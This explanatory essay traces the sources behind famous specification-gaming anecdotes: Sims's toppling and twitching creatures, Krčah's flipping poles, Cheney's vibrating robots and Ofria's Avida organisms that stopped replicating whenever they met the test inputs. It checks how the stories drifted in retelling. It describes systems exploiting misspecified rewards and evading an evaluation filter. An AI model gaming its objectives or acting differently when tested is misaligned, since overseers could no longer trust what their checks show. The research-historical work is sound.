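# Evolved creatures, paused Tetris games and other specification-gaming clips: what happened and how the stories changed

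## What specification gaming is and where the stories were collected

In a clip from a 2017 robotics experiment, a robot arm is supposed to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward is based on the height of the red block's underside. The arm flips the red block over so that its underside faces up, instead of stacking it.

This kind of behaviour is called specification gaming. It satisfies the literal statement of a goal without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term in nearly those words in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, and used the Lego arm as their first example. By then researchers had been swapping similar stories for decades. Simulated creatures fell over instead of walking. A program paused Tetris just before it would have lost, and another collected points in the arcade game Q*bert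 without ever reaching the next level. The stories are short and funny, and people keep using the same few to explain why machines are hard to instruct.

### Scores, searches and emulated consoles

Many of the older clips come from an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for solutions through repeated rounds of random variation and selection. To evolve a walking robot, for example, the program makes a batch of random controllers, runs each one in a simulator and scores it. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and starts the next round with the copies. The automatic score is called the fitness function, and the algorithm selects candidates by this score alone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an intuitive choice of score for a walking robot, the distance it covers before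 it falls. Nothing in the procedure checks that the robot walks, so if a candidate covers more ground another way, such as by rolling, its descendants take over.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The program observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more frequent. In work on Atari games, a common test for such methods, the observation is the raw picture on the screen and the reward usually comes from the game's score. Evolutionary algorithms can also play Atari games, using the score as fitness, and one of them produced the Q*bert player. Fitness and reward are both called objective functions, a general term for any formula that a search or learning program is set up to maximize.

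Several of the game clips also depend on an emulator, software that imitates an old games console and can save and restore its exact state. With an emulator, a researcher can run a game thousands of times without a human player. A program can also try a move, check the result, return to the saved state and try a different move, which no human player could do on the original console. An accurate emulator reproduces the game's faults too, so a learning program can still run into decades-old bugs. An exploit is a way of scoring well that relies on such a bug or on an unintended gap in the rules.

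### How the score and the intention come apart

Krakovna and her co-authors blame the statement of the task rather than the learning algorithm, which did what its objective function specified. They describe several ways a task can be misstated. A designer may give small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn (reward shaping), and those rewards can be worth more than finishing. The description of the end result may also leave something out. To rule out the Lego flip, the designer would have had to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, conditions most people would not think to write down.

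Designers can train the system on human judgements of its behaviour instead of writing the formula, but the system can then exploit anything that misleads the judges or the learned model of their judgements. Another group of cases involves simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues argue that these are relevant outside simulators too, because such a bug is a false assumption about the world that the designer didn't notice making. Their example is a traffic-routing system whose designers assume that the road infrastructure has no software vulnerabilities.

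They also argue that better algorithms make the problem worse. A strong learner can find an intricate solution that a weak one would miss, so a small error in the specification may do no harm until somebody improves the algorithm.

The DeepMind researchers acknowledge in the post that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the bad ones from the good. Their example from the good end is Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. The Lego flip was also unexpected, but the designers were pleased with Move 37 and not with the flip. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score may count the flip as a success. Anyone compiling a list of specification gaming therefore has to judge what someone else wanted.

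### The call for anecdotes

Much of what later writers repeat comes from two published compilations of such stories. The first is an article by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and their co-authors about digital evolution, meaning evolutionary processes that run inside computers. The organisers wanted to preserve stories that had mostly spread by word of mouth, in research groups and as comic relief in conference talks. Scientific papers seldom included them. A researcher whose simulated creatures exploited a bug would fix it, rerun the experiment and publish the run that worked.

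The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, an approach the organisers borrowed from an earlier article organised by Tim Taylor. The article has 53 authors. They put a preprint online in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the article in 2020.

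Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 anecdotes into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, exploits of software or hardware bugs, solutions that went beyond what the experimenters thought possible, and results that resemble living nature. Specification gaming belongs mainly to the first two. The other groups include a table that an evolutionary algorithm designed in the 1990s, which somebody then built and which stayed in use for nearly two decades. The design was surprising, but it was what the researchers had asked for.

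The abstract describes the collection as first-hand and "fact-checked". A first-hand account comes from someone who ran the experiment, whether they wrote it at the time or years later. Most of the anecdotes seem to qualify, since the people who ran the experiments are co-authors of the article. One exception is Adrian Thompson's well-known experiment, in which an evolved circuit depended on chip components with no connection to the main circuit. Thompson is not a co-author, so the account is second-hand, but it is based on his own publications and readers can check it against them.

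The claim of fact-checking is harder to assess, because the article contains no account of who did the checking or against what records. One motive given in the discussion is the wish to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists", which suggests that validation largely meant asking the people who had been there. This is useful, since a researcher who signs a false story in front of 52 colleagues, some of whom know the experiment, takes a real risk. But it does not help much when the witness's memory is the only record. The collection presents two anecdotes from 1997 in the same tone, although one was documented much sooner after the event. The account of a class competition at the University of Texas appeared in the collection about two decades later, while Robert Feldt, who ran the experiment on simulated aircraft landings, had a paper on it in print the following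 year.

The collection doesn't measure how often such surprises happen. Volunteers sent in the stories because they were good stories, the organisers kept the best of them, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, and as practitioners they have a feel for it that outsiders lack. They propose surveying practitioners to measure how common surprise is, but note that even a survey would rely on self-report.

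### The public list

On 2 April 2018, less than a month after the preprint, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna posted *Specification gaming examples in AI* on her blog, with a link to a public spreadsheet. She had merged several existing lists, including those by the writer Gwern Branwen, the researcher Alex Irpan and Lehman's group, and asked readers to submit more cases through an online form. The spreadsheet covers reinforcement learning and other methods as well as evolution.

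In a copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024, the columns are mostly about where a story comes from. Each row has a title, a short description, a link to a video or image if there is one, the authors, the original source, and a credit for whoever supplied the story. A later copy has columns for the type of AI system, the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. For the Lego arm, the intended goal is to stack the red block on the blue one, and the misspecified goal is to maximise the height of the red block's bottom face.

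That later copy is wrongly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is a different failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes cases of it. In these cases the designers get the reward right, but the system uses its abilities in a new situation to pursue a goal they didn't intend. Krakovna's spreadsheet links to a separate list of them.

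Krakovna admits that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category". She restricts the list to behaviours that are clearly hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely poor. She decides for herself which submissions qualify, and others could decide differently. For example, she lists Thompson's circuit as a hack, but Lehman's group placed it among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. According to a note on another entry, about a key that reappears in the game Montezuma's Revenge, the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature.

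A reader of Krakovna's blog raised a different objection, which Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* preserves in its copy of the page. The reader said that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest that the system knows what the user wants and decides to ignore it. The definition doesn't imply this. An evolutionary algorithm contains nothing that represents the designer's wishes, and the Lego arm had no information about stacking beyond its reward. But the vocabulary does encourage the misreading, and the jokes that accompany the clips encourage it more.

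The list became much more popular than Krakovna had expected. In a later review of it, she put her total effort at around ten hours, gave most of the credit to the people who had found the examples, and thought the list appealed to people partly because the stories are fun to read. She also described using it in argument, where people told of one case tend to answer that the designer could just close the loophole, but find that answer less convincing when told of fifty. Posts on the forum LessWrong were linking to the list as late as July 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes its early examples from the DeepMind post that was developed alongside the list.

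The list began with 30 entries in April 2018, and the form had brought in 20 more by the time of Krakovna's review. The 2020 DeepMind post puts the total at around 60. The copy from April 2024 has 62 rows and the later one has 69, with chatbots and other language models among the additions. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, she counts more than 70. About 70 is a fair estimate of the current size. Longterm Wiki's summary puts it at "hundreds", which none of the copies supports.

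Almost every row in the spreadsheet gives a source that readers can open, including the four entries from anonymous submitters, each of which cites a named work. Some sources are just online posts, such as a pseudonymous tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards and a Hacker News comment about an image classifier. No column shows whether anyone has checked the story or how long after the event it was first told. Some users have nevertheless treated inclusion on the list as proof that a story is true. One wrote that before the list existed, they could never be sure the example they had in mind had actually happened, and that now they had a supply of examples that had.

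The two compilations are also not independent of each other. Of the 62 rows in the 2024 copy, 12 credit the collection by Lehman's group for bringing the story to the list, and two more have no earlier source than that collection. An anecdote that appears in both compilations therefore usually comes from a single witness.

Short descriptions and repeated copying also allow drift, a change of fact, cause or emphasis between the original record and a later retelling. In the 2024 copy, an entry about a game that simulates evolution describes creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. In the later copy, the same title and author appear with a different story, about creatures that ate their own young, which comes from a 1994 simulation. It is unclear whether the error arose in Krakovna's spreadsheet or in the copying. Someone who relied on the later copy would now pass on a false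 account with a proper citation.

### Four questions to ask of each story

Neither Lehman's group nor Krakovna set out to grade the evidence behind the individual stories. Four questions do most of that work.

1. Who saw it? The best witness ran the experiment and puts a name to the account. Someone who read the story in a compilation is not a witness, however careful the compilation.
2. Did anyone write it down at the time? A paper or a blog post from the same year fixes the details before years of retelling can improve them. An honest account from twenty years later can still be right about the main event and wrong about the cause or the numbers.
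3. Does a recording or the code survive? A recording settles what happened on the screen but often leaves the reason open. With the code, an outsider can read the fitness function or the reward and work out why the behaviour scored well. Fewer than half the rows in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list have a link to a video or image.
4. Has anyone reproduced it? A second team that gets the same behaviour from the same set-up removes most doubts. A failed attempt counts for less, because an evolutionary algorithm depends on random variation and a new run may settle on another trick altogether. Emulated games are the easiest case, since anyone who has the same version of the game and the exact sequence of button presses can play the exploit back.

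## Simulated creatures that fell, twitched and vibrated instead of walking

Some of the oldest specification-gaming stories still told come from Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures. In 1994 Sims, who worked at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, published two papers and a short film about creatures made of blocks that evolved to swim, walk and jump in a simulated world. The stories are about the attempts that went wrong. On land, tall creatures scored well by falling over. In water, some swimmers twitched small body parts and shot forward at impossible speeds. Creatures bred for jumping flew into the air when two of their parts knocked together.

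Lehman and colleagues tell all three stories in their 2018 collection, which Sims co-authored. But the collection appeared 24 years after the experiments, and Sims's 1994 papers confirm some parts of the account much better than others.

### How Sims evolved bodies and controllers together

Before Sims, researchers had mostly used evolution and similar methods to find controllers for bodies that a person had designed, such as two-dimensional stick figures. Sims evolved the bodies too. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), the page that accompanies his film, describes how the program copied, combined and mutated each creature's "virtual genes of coded growth instructions".

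These instructions formed a small network of nodes. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to the rest of the body, and how far that joint could bend. Connections between nodes determined how the blocks fitted together. A node connected to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, such as a tail or a segmented leg, and two connections to the same node produced a pair of matching limbs. A single mutation could therefore change a creature's whole build, for example by lengthening every segment of a leg at once.

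Each block contained part of the controller. Sensors reported the angles of the joints, contact with a surface and, in some experiments, the direction of a light. Their signals passed through a few simple units, which Sims called neurons, and came out as forces on the joints. These neurons could do more than the units in an ordinary neural network because Sims provided 23 functions for them, including addition, comparison, memory and wave generators that kept a rhythm even when their input didn't change. The program copied the controller along with the block, so a new leg had its own controls. Sims also limited the force at each joint according to the thickness of the blocks it joined.

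A typical population had 300 creatures, and each trial lasted about ten simulated seconds. The top fifth survived each round, and the fittest left the most offspring, some of which combined the instructions of two parents. A hundred generations took around three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel computer made by Sims's employer.

At those settings, a run of 100 generations tested up to about 24,000 new bodies. Sims said that watching every trial and scoring it by hand would take too much patience. He ran many separate evolutions and looked at the most successful creatures from each. A trick could have been spreading through the population for dozens of generations before he saw it.

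### Tall bodies that fell over

To evolve walking, Sims scored creatures on their speed over the ground, ignoring vertical movement. Lehman and colleagues describe the measure as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snakelike movements, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over when the simulation began. Some of them somersaulted, which carried them farther.

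A taller body moves farther when it falls, so it scores higher on average ground speed. Suppose a thin, rigid tower of height h metres stands on its end, with its centre of mass h/2 above the ground. If it topples without slipping at the base, its centre of mass ends up h/2 to the side. Over a ten-second trial, its average ground speed is therefore h/20 metres per second, which is 0.1 for a 2-metre tower and 0.5 for a 10-metre tower. Neither tower needs a working joint. In an early generation, when many of the random bodies hardly move, even 0.1 may be a good score, and any mutation that makes the tower taller raises the score in proportion.

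Plain toppling also wastes most of the available energy. A uniform tower of mass m and height h releases mgh/2 as it falls, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If all of this energy went into forward motion, the tower would reach a speed of √(gh), or about 10 metres per second for a height of 10 metres. A real tower moves forward far more slowly because it loses much of its energy when it hits the ground. A body that rolls on after landing keeps some of that energy, so somersaulting also helps.

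Sims fixed this by letting the bodies fall before scoring started. He ran each simulation with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height. He then switched on the controller and measured speed. Without friction, the ground can push a body upwards but not sideways, so a collapsing creature sinks roughly in place. A body that toppled in this phase began its trial lying down and gained nothing from its height.

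A tower with a broad, flat base could in principle still have exploited falling, because it would stay upright through the settling phase and its joints could push it over once the trial began. Neither Sims nor Lehman's group mentions such a creature. Perhaps the bodies that travelled farthest were too thin to balance.

Sims took a similar precaution in his other project of that year, in which pairs of creatures competed for a cube. After eight simulated seconds, a creature scored higher the closer it was to the cube and the farther away its opponent was. A tall body could win by falling on the cube, a strategy Sims called "inelegant". To prevent this, he let each body collapse before the contest and then pushed it behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start farther back.

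Some creatures in the finished contest experiments still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward and landing on top of it, and Sims listed this among the successful methods. Falling was not acceptable in the walking experiment, which was meant to produce creatures that kept moving.

### Swimmers that twitched and jumpers that hit themselves

Sims simulated water by turning off gravity and adding drag to every moving surface. Fitness was swimming speed. This time the problem came from how his program calculated motion.

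A simulator calculates movement in short intervals called time steps. At each step, it computes the forces and uses them to move everything forward. The simplest version, Euler's method, uses only the velocities and forces at the start of the step. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims used this method at first, and it worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when motion was faster. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the errors, and travelled through the water at unrealistic speeds.

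A block bouncing on a spring can serve as an illustration, with the block standing in for the twitching part. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity, Δt the time step, and ω its angular frequency, a measure of how fast it oscillates. At each step Euler's method computes:

- new x = x + vΔt
- new v = v − ω²xΔt

The block's energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), which should stay constant without friction. Putting the new values into this formula gives the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωΔt)². That factor is always greater than 1, so the energy grows at every step. If ωΔt = 0.1, each step adds 1 per cent, and after 100 steps the energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times its starting value.

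The energy error grows quickly with speed. If the block oscillates twice as fast and the time step stays the same, each step adds 4 per cent, and 100 steps multiply the energy by about 50. In Sims's water, drag also removed energy, so slow paddling would have gained little or nothing from the error, but a quick enough twitch could have gained more energy than it lost to drag.

Lehman and colleagues report only that Sims patched this exploit. The fix was probably the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which the simulator in his paper on swimming and walking uses. This method samples the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step. Rapid twitching then mainly makes the simulation slower. It may even have counted against a creature, because the program skipped the slowest simulations when it selected parents.

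For jumping, Sims measured how high the lowest part of the creature rose above the ground. A bug in the code that detects collisions and works out the rebound spoiled this experiment. If the corners of two of a creature's own parts met in a certain way, an error threw the whole body into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". They don't explain what the faulty code computed, and again say only that Sims fixed it. The collision code in his 1994 papers shortened the time step when blocks overlapped too deeply, and used sudden impulses for fast impacts and spring-like forces for slow ones. Some of these safeguards may date from the repair, but neither Sims's papers nor the later collection connects them to it.

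### What Sims wrote down in 1994

The next table compares what Sims published at the time with what he and his co-authors published in 2018. It includes two problems that the collection leaves out.

| Behaviour | Sims's 1994 papers | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tall bodies fall over on land | State the problem in a sentence and describe the fix | Add the tall, rigid bodies, the somersaults and the ten-second average |
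| Bodies fall onto the cube | State the problem and describe two precautions | No mention |
| Swimmers push off once and then coast | Give extra weight to speed late in the trial | No mention |
| Swimmers twitch to gain energy | Give a general warning about energy leaks and rounding errors | Add Euler's method, the small twitching parts and the unrealistic speeds |
| Jumpers knock their own parts together | Give the same general warning | Add the colliding corners and the launch |

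Of the three famous stories, the one about falling has the best support. Sims wrote in 1994 that it can be necessary to keep land creatures from reaching high speeds simply by falling over, and he described the settling phase that prevented this. He did not explicitly say that he had seen it happen, but he probably had, since few people would add a phase to a simulator to prevent a problem they had never encountered.

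The stories of the twitching swimmers and self-launching jumpers depend much more on recollection. Sims warned in both papers that any bug that leaked energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited", and called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. He seems to have seen it happen several times, but he named no creature or particular bug, so a reader in 1994 could not have reconstructed either story from the warning.

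In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay from about 1999, the literary scholar Hayles retells the story with creatures that grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world conserved momentum. She ties the story to Sims's printed warning, but the paddles appear in neither of his papers. She may have got that detail from a videotape that Sims had lent to her colleague Nicholas Gessler, or from Gessler himself, whom she thanks for many of the essay's ideas.

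The details differ from the later version, in which the creatures jump and colliding corners cause the problem. Hayles could be describing the same bug from memory, or a related one. But a story about creatures that moved by hitting themselves was circulating nearly twenty years before the call for anecdotes, so it is unlikely to be a false memory Sims supplied for the collection.

Hayles's essay is also an early example of the story changing in retelling. Sims presented falling onto the cube as a strategy that his starting zones helped to prevent. Hayles writes that it happened, with creatures evolving to exceptional heights and controlling the cube by falling on it before their opponents arrived. She may well be right about that. But she also describes the sloping plane as a formula that took account of a creature's height, and later says that Sims limited how tall the creatures could get.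 His papers contain no such limit. He restricted the number of blocks in a body and made tall creatures start farther back.

### What the footage shows

The film mostly shows successful creatures. They come from many independent simulations, and Sims had selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for the green cube. The film runs for 4 minutes and 8 seconds, although the catalogue entry for *Evolved Virtual Creatures* at ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, gives its length as a rounded five minutes.

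The failures are in separate recordings. Sims links to outtakes called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which he says show "unexpected methods of cheating", but he doesn't list the methods. He also links to a 1994 episode of the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, which has more footage and shows the presenter, Alan Alda, discussing the project.

Lehman and colleagues link to a video of the falling creature and print stills. One still shows a tall body at the start of a trial, and another shows a series of positions as it falls and somersaults. This is good evidence that such a body existed and moved as described. The images can't establish which fitness function the body evolved under, so readers still rely on Sims for that. The collection has no picture or video link for the twitching swimmers or the self-launching jumpers, the two stories for which one would be most useful.

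### A rebuilt system and a different set of tricks

Few researchers tried to repeat Sims's work in the following years, partly because it needed so much computing power. Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. Both worked for MathEngine, which sold physics simulation software, and they used its product instead of writing their own simulator. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that most of the design was identical to Sims's. The main differences were the physics software, rounded cylinders instead of blocks, and joints that turned towards a target angle.

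Their creatures did learn to swim and crawl, but the researchers found the fitness function "surprisingly difficult to get right", even when all they wanted was forward movement. At first they measured how far a creature's centre of mass had moved by the end of the trial. In the water, this often selected bodies that gave one good push and then drifted to a halt. These bodies beat most of the random competition in the early generations, and their descendants filled the population. A creature that repeated the stroke would have gone farther, but often no series of small mutations led from one push to a steady stroke without losing fitness on the way, so the population got stuck.

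Sims had dealt with this problem by giving more weight to speed in the final part of the trial. Taylor and Massey tried the same kind of weighting and found that it helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Longer trials might have helped too, but they would have made the runs slower. Taylor and Massey also could never be sure that a creature would keep moving after a trial ended, however long it was.

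Other bodies began the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without taking the creature anywhere. This is similar to Sims's falling tower, since a change of posture counted as travel in both cases. Among other remedies, Taylor and Massey tried measuring the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least.

Taylor and Massey also had trouble with the physics. Some creatures moved so violently that the software could not work out the forces within its time step of 0.05 seconds, and errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. They added checks that ended a trial after too many warnings from the software, or as soon as a creature had visibly exploded. They don't report that any creature scored higher by exploding, but without the checks a measure based on distance could easily have rewarded it.

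So a second team, using much the same genetic system, ran into both of the general problems Sims had described: scores that rewarded the wrong movement and physics that broke under strain. They don't report a tall body falling over, and they had less time for land creatures than for swimmers. Their work supports Sims's general warning more than his individual stories. One advantage of their account is that they wrote the failures down soon after the experiments, in a paper about the system itself.

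Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough specification could presumably rule out every undesired behaviour, but that writing one would defeat one purpose of the system, which was to produce creatures from a short, high-level description of what they should do. A designer who has to anticipate every bad way of moving still does much of the work by hand.

### Krčah's jumping towers

Peter Krčah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work using a different simulator. He wanted a more efficient way to evolve bodies and controllers together, and published his method in 2008. One task required the creatures to jump as high as possible, and Lehman and colleagues, including Krčah, described what went wrong.

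His first fitness measure was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that got about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that stood still. If a jumper's centre of gravity starts halfway up its body, at 7.5 centimetres, a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5. A motionless 29-centimetre tower whose centre of gravity is also halfway up gets the same score, and a taller one gets a higher score.

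Krčah then changed the fitness measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start of each test, so a tower that stood still scored nothing. Krčah saw from the new results that some creatures were extremely tall and had improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold.

He watched them and found that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As its body turned over, the foot, which was the block the program measured, swung high into the air. One caption in the collection calls this pole-vaulting, which is a little misleading because the creature doesn't vault over anything and the pole is its own body.

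Sims's 1994 measure, the height of the creature's lowest part, would probably have stopped both tricks. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at every moment, a standing tower scores zero because its base is on the ground. A flipped pole gains very little because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air. Krčah's second measure failed because it kept tracking the same block after that block was no longer the lowest. The two measures sound almost the same in words, so even a careful researcher could pick the weaker one.

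The evidence for this story is fairly good. Krčah put his name to the account ten years after his paper, and the collection includes a picture of the flipping creature and a link to a video.

### Cheney's vibrating robots

In 2013, Nick Cheney, Robert MacCurdy, Jeff Clune and Hod Lipson published work in which they evolved soft robots with bodies made of many small cells of different materials. All four later joined Lehman and colleagues as co-authors. The exploit began with a rule for saving computing time.

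A shorter time step makes a simulation more accurate but slower. The simulator used the number of cells in a robot's body to estimate how short the step had to be. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps, so evolution could change the accuracy of the physics by changing the number of cells.

The successful robots shrank to only a few cells. Because the simulation's time steps were so long, the cells at the bottom could pass into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then applied an upward force to push them out, which added energy that the robots hadn't generated themselves. The robots vibrated against the ground and drifted quickly across it.

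In a hypothetical example, a cell moving downwards at 1 metre per second can sink up to 1 millimetre into the ground during a step of a thousandth of a second, or up to 10 millimetres during a step ten times as long. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much.

The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce penetration. Sims's published simulator already guarded against this kind of error by shortening the step whenever parts sank too far into each other or into the ground. It based this correction on the measured overlap, whereas Cheney's simulator estimated a suitable step from the number of cells.

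The written account of this exploit came only five years after the 2013 paper, a much shorter gap than for Sims. It also describes the mechanism more specifically than the story of the self-launching jumpers does. Lehman's group give the rule, how the bodies changed in response, and each part of the repair, so an outsider could build a simulator with the same flaw and see whether small bodies take over.

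### Confusions of cause and of clip

Sims's experiment produced falling towers because its fitness function counted a fall as travel, so a retelling that blames a physics bug gets the cause wrong. Gravity and the ground worked as intended, and the centre of a real wooden tower would also move sideways as it fell. No improvement to the simulator would have fixed the problem. The twitching swimmers, by contrast, came from a fault in the simulator. Sims wanted fast swimmers and measured swimming speed, but the simulator gave some of them energy that real water would not.

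Lehman and colleagues keep the two causes apart by telling the stories in separate parts of the collection. A one-sentence summary about creatures that cheated at walking can easily lose the difference. The difference matters for drawing lessons, because fixing the falling towers meant changing when scoring began, while fixing the twitching swimmers meant changing how the program computed motion. Krčah's motionless tower is the clearest case of a bad score, since it involves no movement that a simulator could compute incorrectly.

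A later creature is also easily mistaken for one of Sims's. In 2018, the year the collection went online, the researcher David Ha published an experiment in which a simulated two-legged walker could change the dimensions of its legs while it learned to cross a course. When Ha removed the limits on those dimensions, the walker grew so tall that it could fall over and land at the finish. Both stories involve a tall body that falls instead of walking, but Ha used reinforcement learning and started from an existing two-dimensional walker, whereas Sims evolved whole bodies in three dimensions from random instructions. If a version of the story has a creature growing long legs and toppling across a finish line, it describes Ha's experiment, because Sims's creatures had no finish line and were scored on average speed.

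Hobbyist programmers with YouTube channels, such as Code Bullet, also film their own simulated bodies learning to walk, and these bodies stumble, flail and exploit the physics too. Such clips can illustrate the general problem, but they are separate experiments with their own software and scores. Anyone who wants to show Sims's falling creature can use the video that Lehman's group link to.

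## Evolved programs that played dead, deleted the answers or crashed their opponents

Sims evolved bodies in a simulated world, and their tricks depended on gravity, drag and collisions. Other researchers have evolved plain computer code, whose best-known tricks defeated the test or contest meant to judge it. Digital organisms "played dead" while a researcher measured them. A system for repairing software produced a program that deleted the answer files. A game-playing program won by making its opponents run out of memory.

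### Organisms that stopped during the test

Charles Ofria ran the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, where researchers used a program called Avida to study digital organisms. Each organism is a string of commands that makes copies of itself, and the copies sometimes contain random errors. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, which crowd out the rest without anyone selecting them. The researchers also supply numbers, and when an organism performs a task with them, such as adding two together, they reward it by running its code faster, which lets it copy itself faster.

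Ofria was studying what happens when mutations are so frequent that a fast copier can lose to a slower one if its code is fragile and mutations damage most of its offspring. "Organisms can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations," his colleague Claus Wilke explained in a Caltech article. To study robustness separately, Ofria wanted to stop speed from improving.

According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the new organism alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they started to climb again.

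Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A mutant that made no copies during the test did not test as faster than its parent, so the filter let it through. In the main population, it received other numbers, performed its tasks and replicated quickly.

Lehman's group don't give the order of the mutations, but the filter's rule suggests how the trick could have evolved. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop on the test numbers and changes nothing else. The filter keeps it, and it loses little in the main population, where those numbers seldom come up. One of its descendants then acquires a mutation that speeds it up. Parent and offspring both score zero in the test, so the filter keeps the offspring too. Every later improvement in speed also passes the filter, as long as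 the stopping rule survives.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. An organism could, for example, perform a task only when an input number was odd.

Suppose a mutant performs a new task with probability p, and the filter catches it only if it performs the task during the test. It then passes with probability 1 − p. In the example Lehman's group give, p is 0.5 and half of such mutants pass. At p = 0.9 only a tenth pass, but they go on to perform the task nine times out of ten. At p = 0.1 nearly all pass but gain very little. If the gain in speed is proportional to p, the average gain per mutant is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

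That average makes the filter look better than it was, because one missed mutant can be enough to defeat it. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of an escaped mutant faced no further test. If the same kind of mutation arises n times and the filter catches each case with probability p, the chance of catching them all is pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 20 this is about 0.12, which leaves an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one.

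Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Holding back no longer helped, presumably because the rate he now checked was the one that determined how many descendants an organism left.

### Where the story was first told

Science writer Carl Zimmer published the story 13 years before Lehman's group put their collection online. It appears near the end of his article on Avida for the magazine *Discover* (Zimmer, 2005). The copy on his website is dated May, but the article was already on the cover in February, when The Panda's Thumb congratulated him on it in *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005). The famous phrase comes from Ofria, who told Zimmer that when the organisms were in a test environment, "they said, 'Let's play dead.'"

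In both versions the organisms responded to the numbers in the test. Zimmer writes that Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting, and doesn't mention the study of robustness. In his version the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the later one they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would get a mutant past the filter, but an organism that only ignores the numbers can still copy itself at its basic speed. Zimmer also leaves out the random inputs and the final fix. He quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting", so Ofria may not have found the fix by then, or he may have been simplifying for a reporter.

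*Specification Gaming Examples*, the spreadsheet behind Krakovna's list, cites a different original source, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues, 2001). The paper's abstract describes 40 pairs of populations, in which one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two compete at increasing mutation rates, the slower one eventually won in every case.

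The abstract doesn't mention a filter against fast mutants or organisms that stopped during a test. The experiment also needed replication rates to differ, since its purpose was to set fast organisms against slow ones. Lehman's group cite the paper for the research on high mutation rates and say the anecdote happened during that research. The paper credited in the spreadsheet is therefore a source for the research, and Zimmer's article is a much better citation for the episode. The connection also makes the episode's date uncertain, because the journal accepted the paper in June 2001 but Zimmer wrote in 2005 that the episode had happened "not long ago".

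The credit probably reached the spreadsheet through Muehlhauser's (2021) blog post, *Treacherous turns in the wild*. Muehlhauser heard of the story from Carl Shulman, who had noticed it in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the 2018 collection. In a footnote, he places the events within the research that Wilke's group published. Muehlhauser's summary ends when the organisms get past the random inputs, but he quotes the whole passage, including the fix, below it. The spreadsheet has almost the same summary without the quotation, so a reader who relies on it would think that Ofria never solved the problem.

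### "Pretended", "realised" and "deceived"

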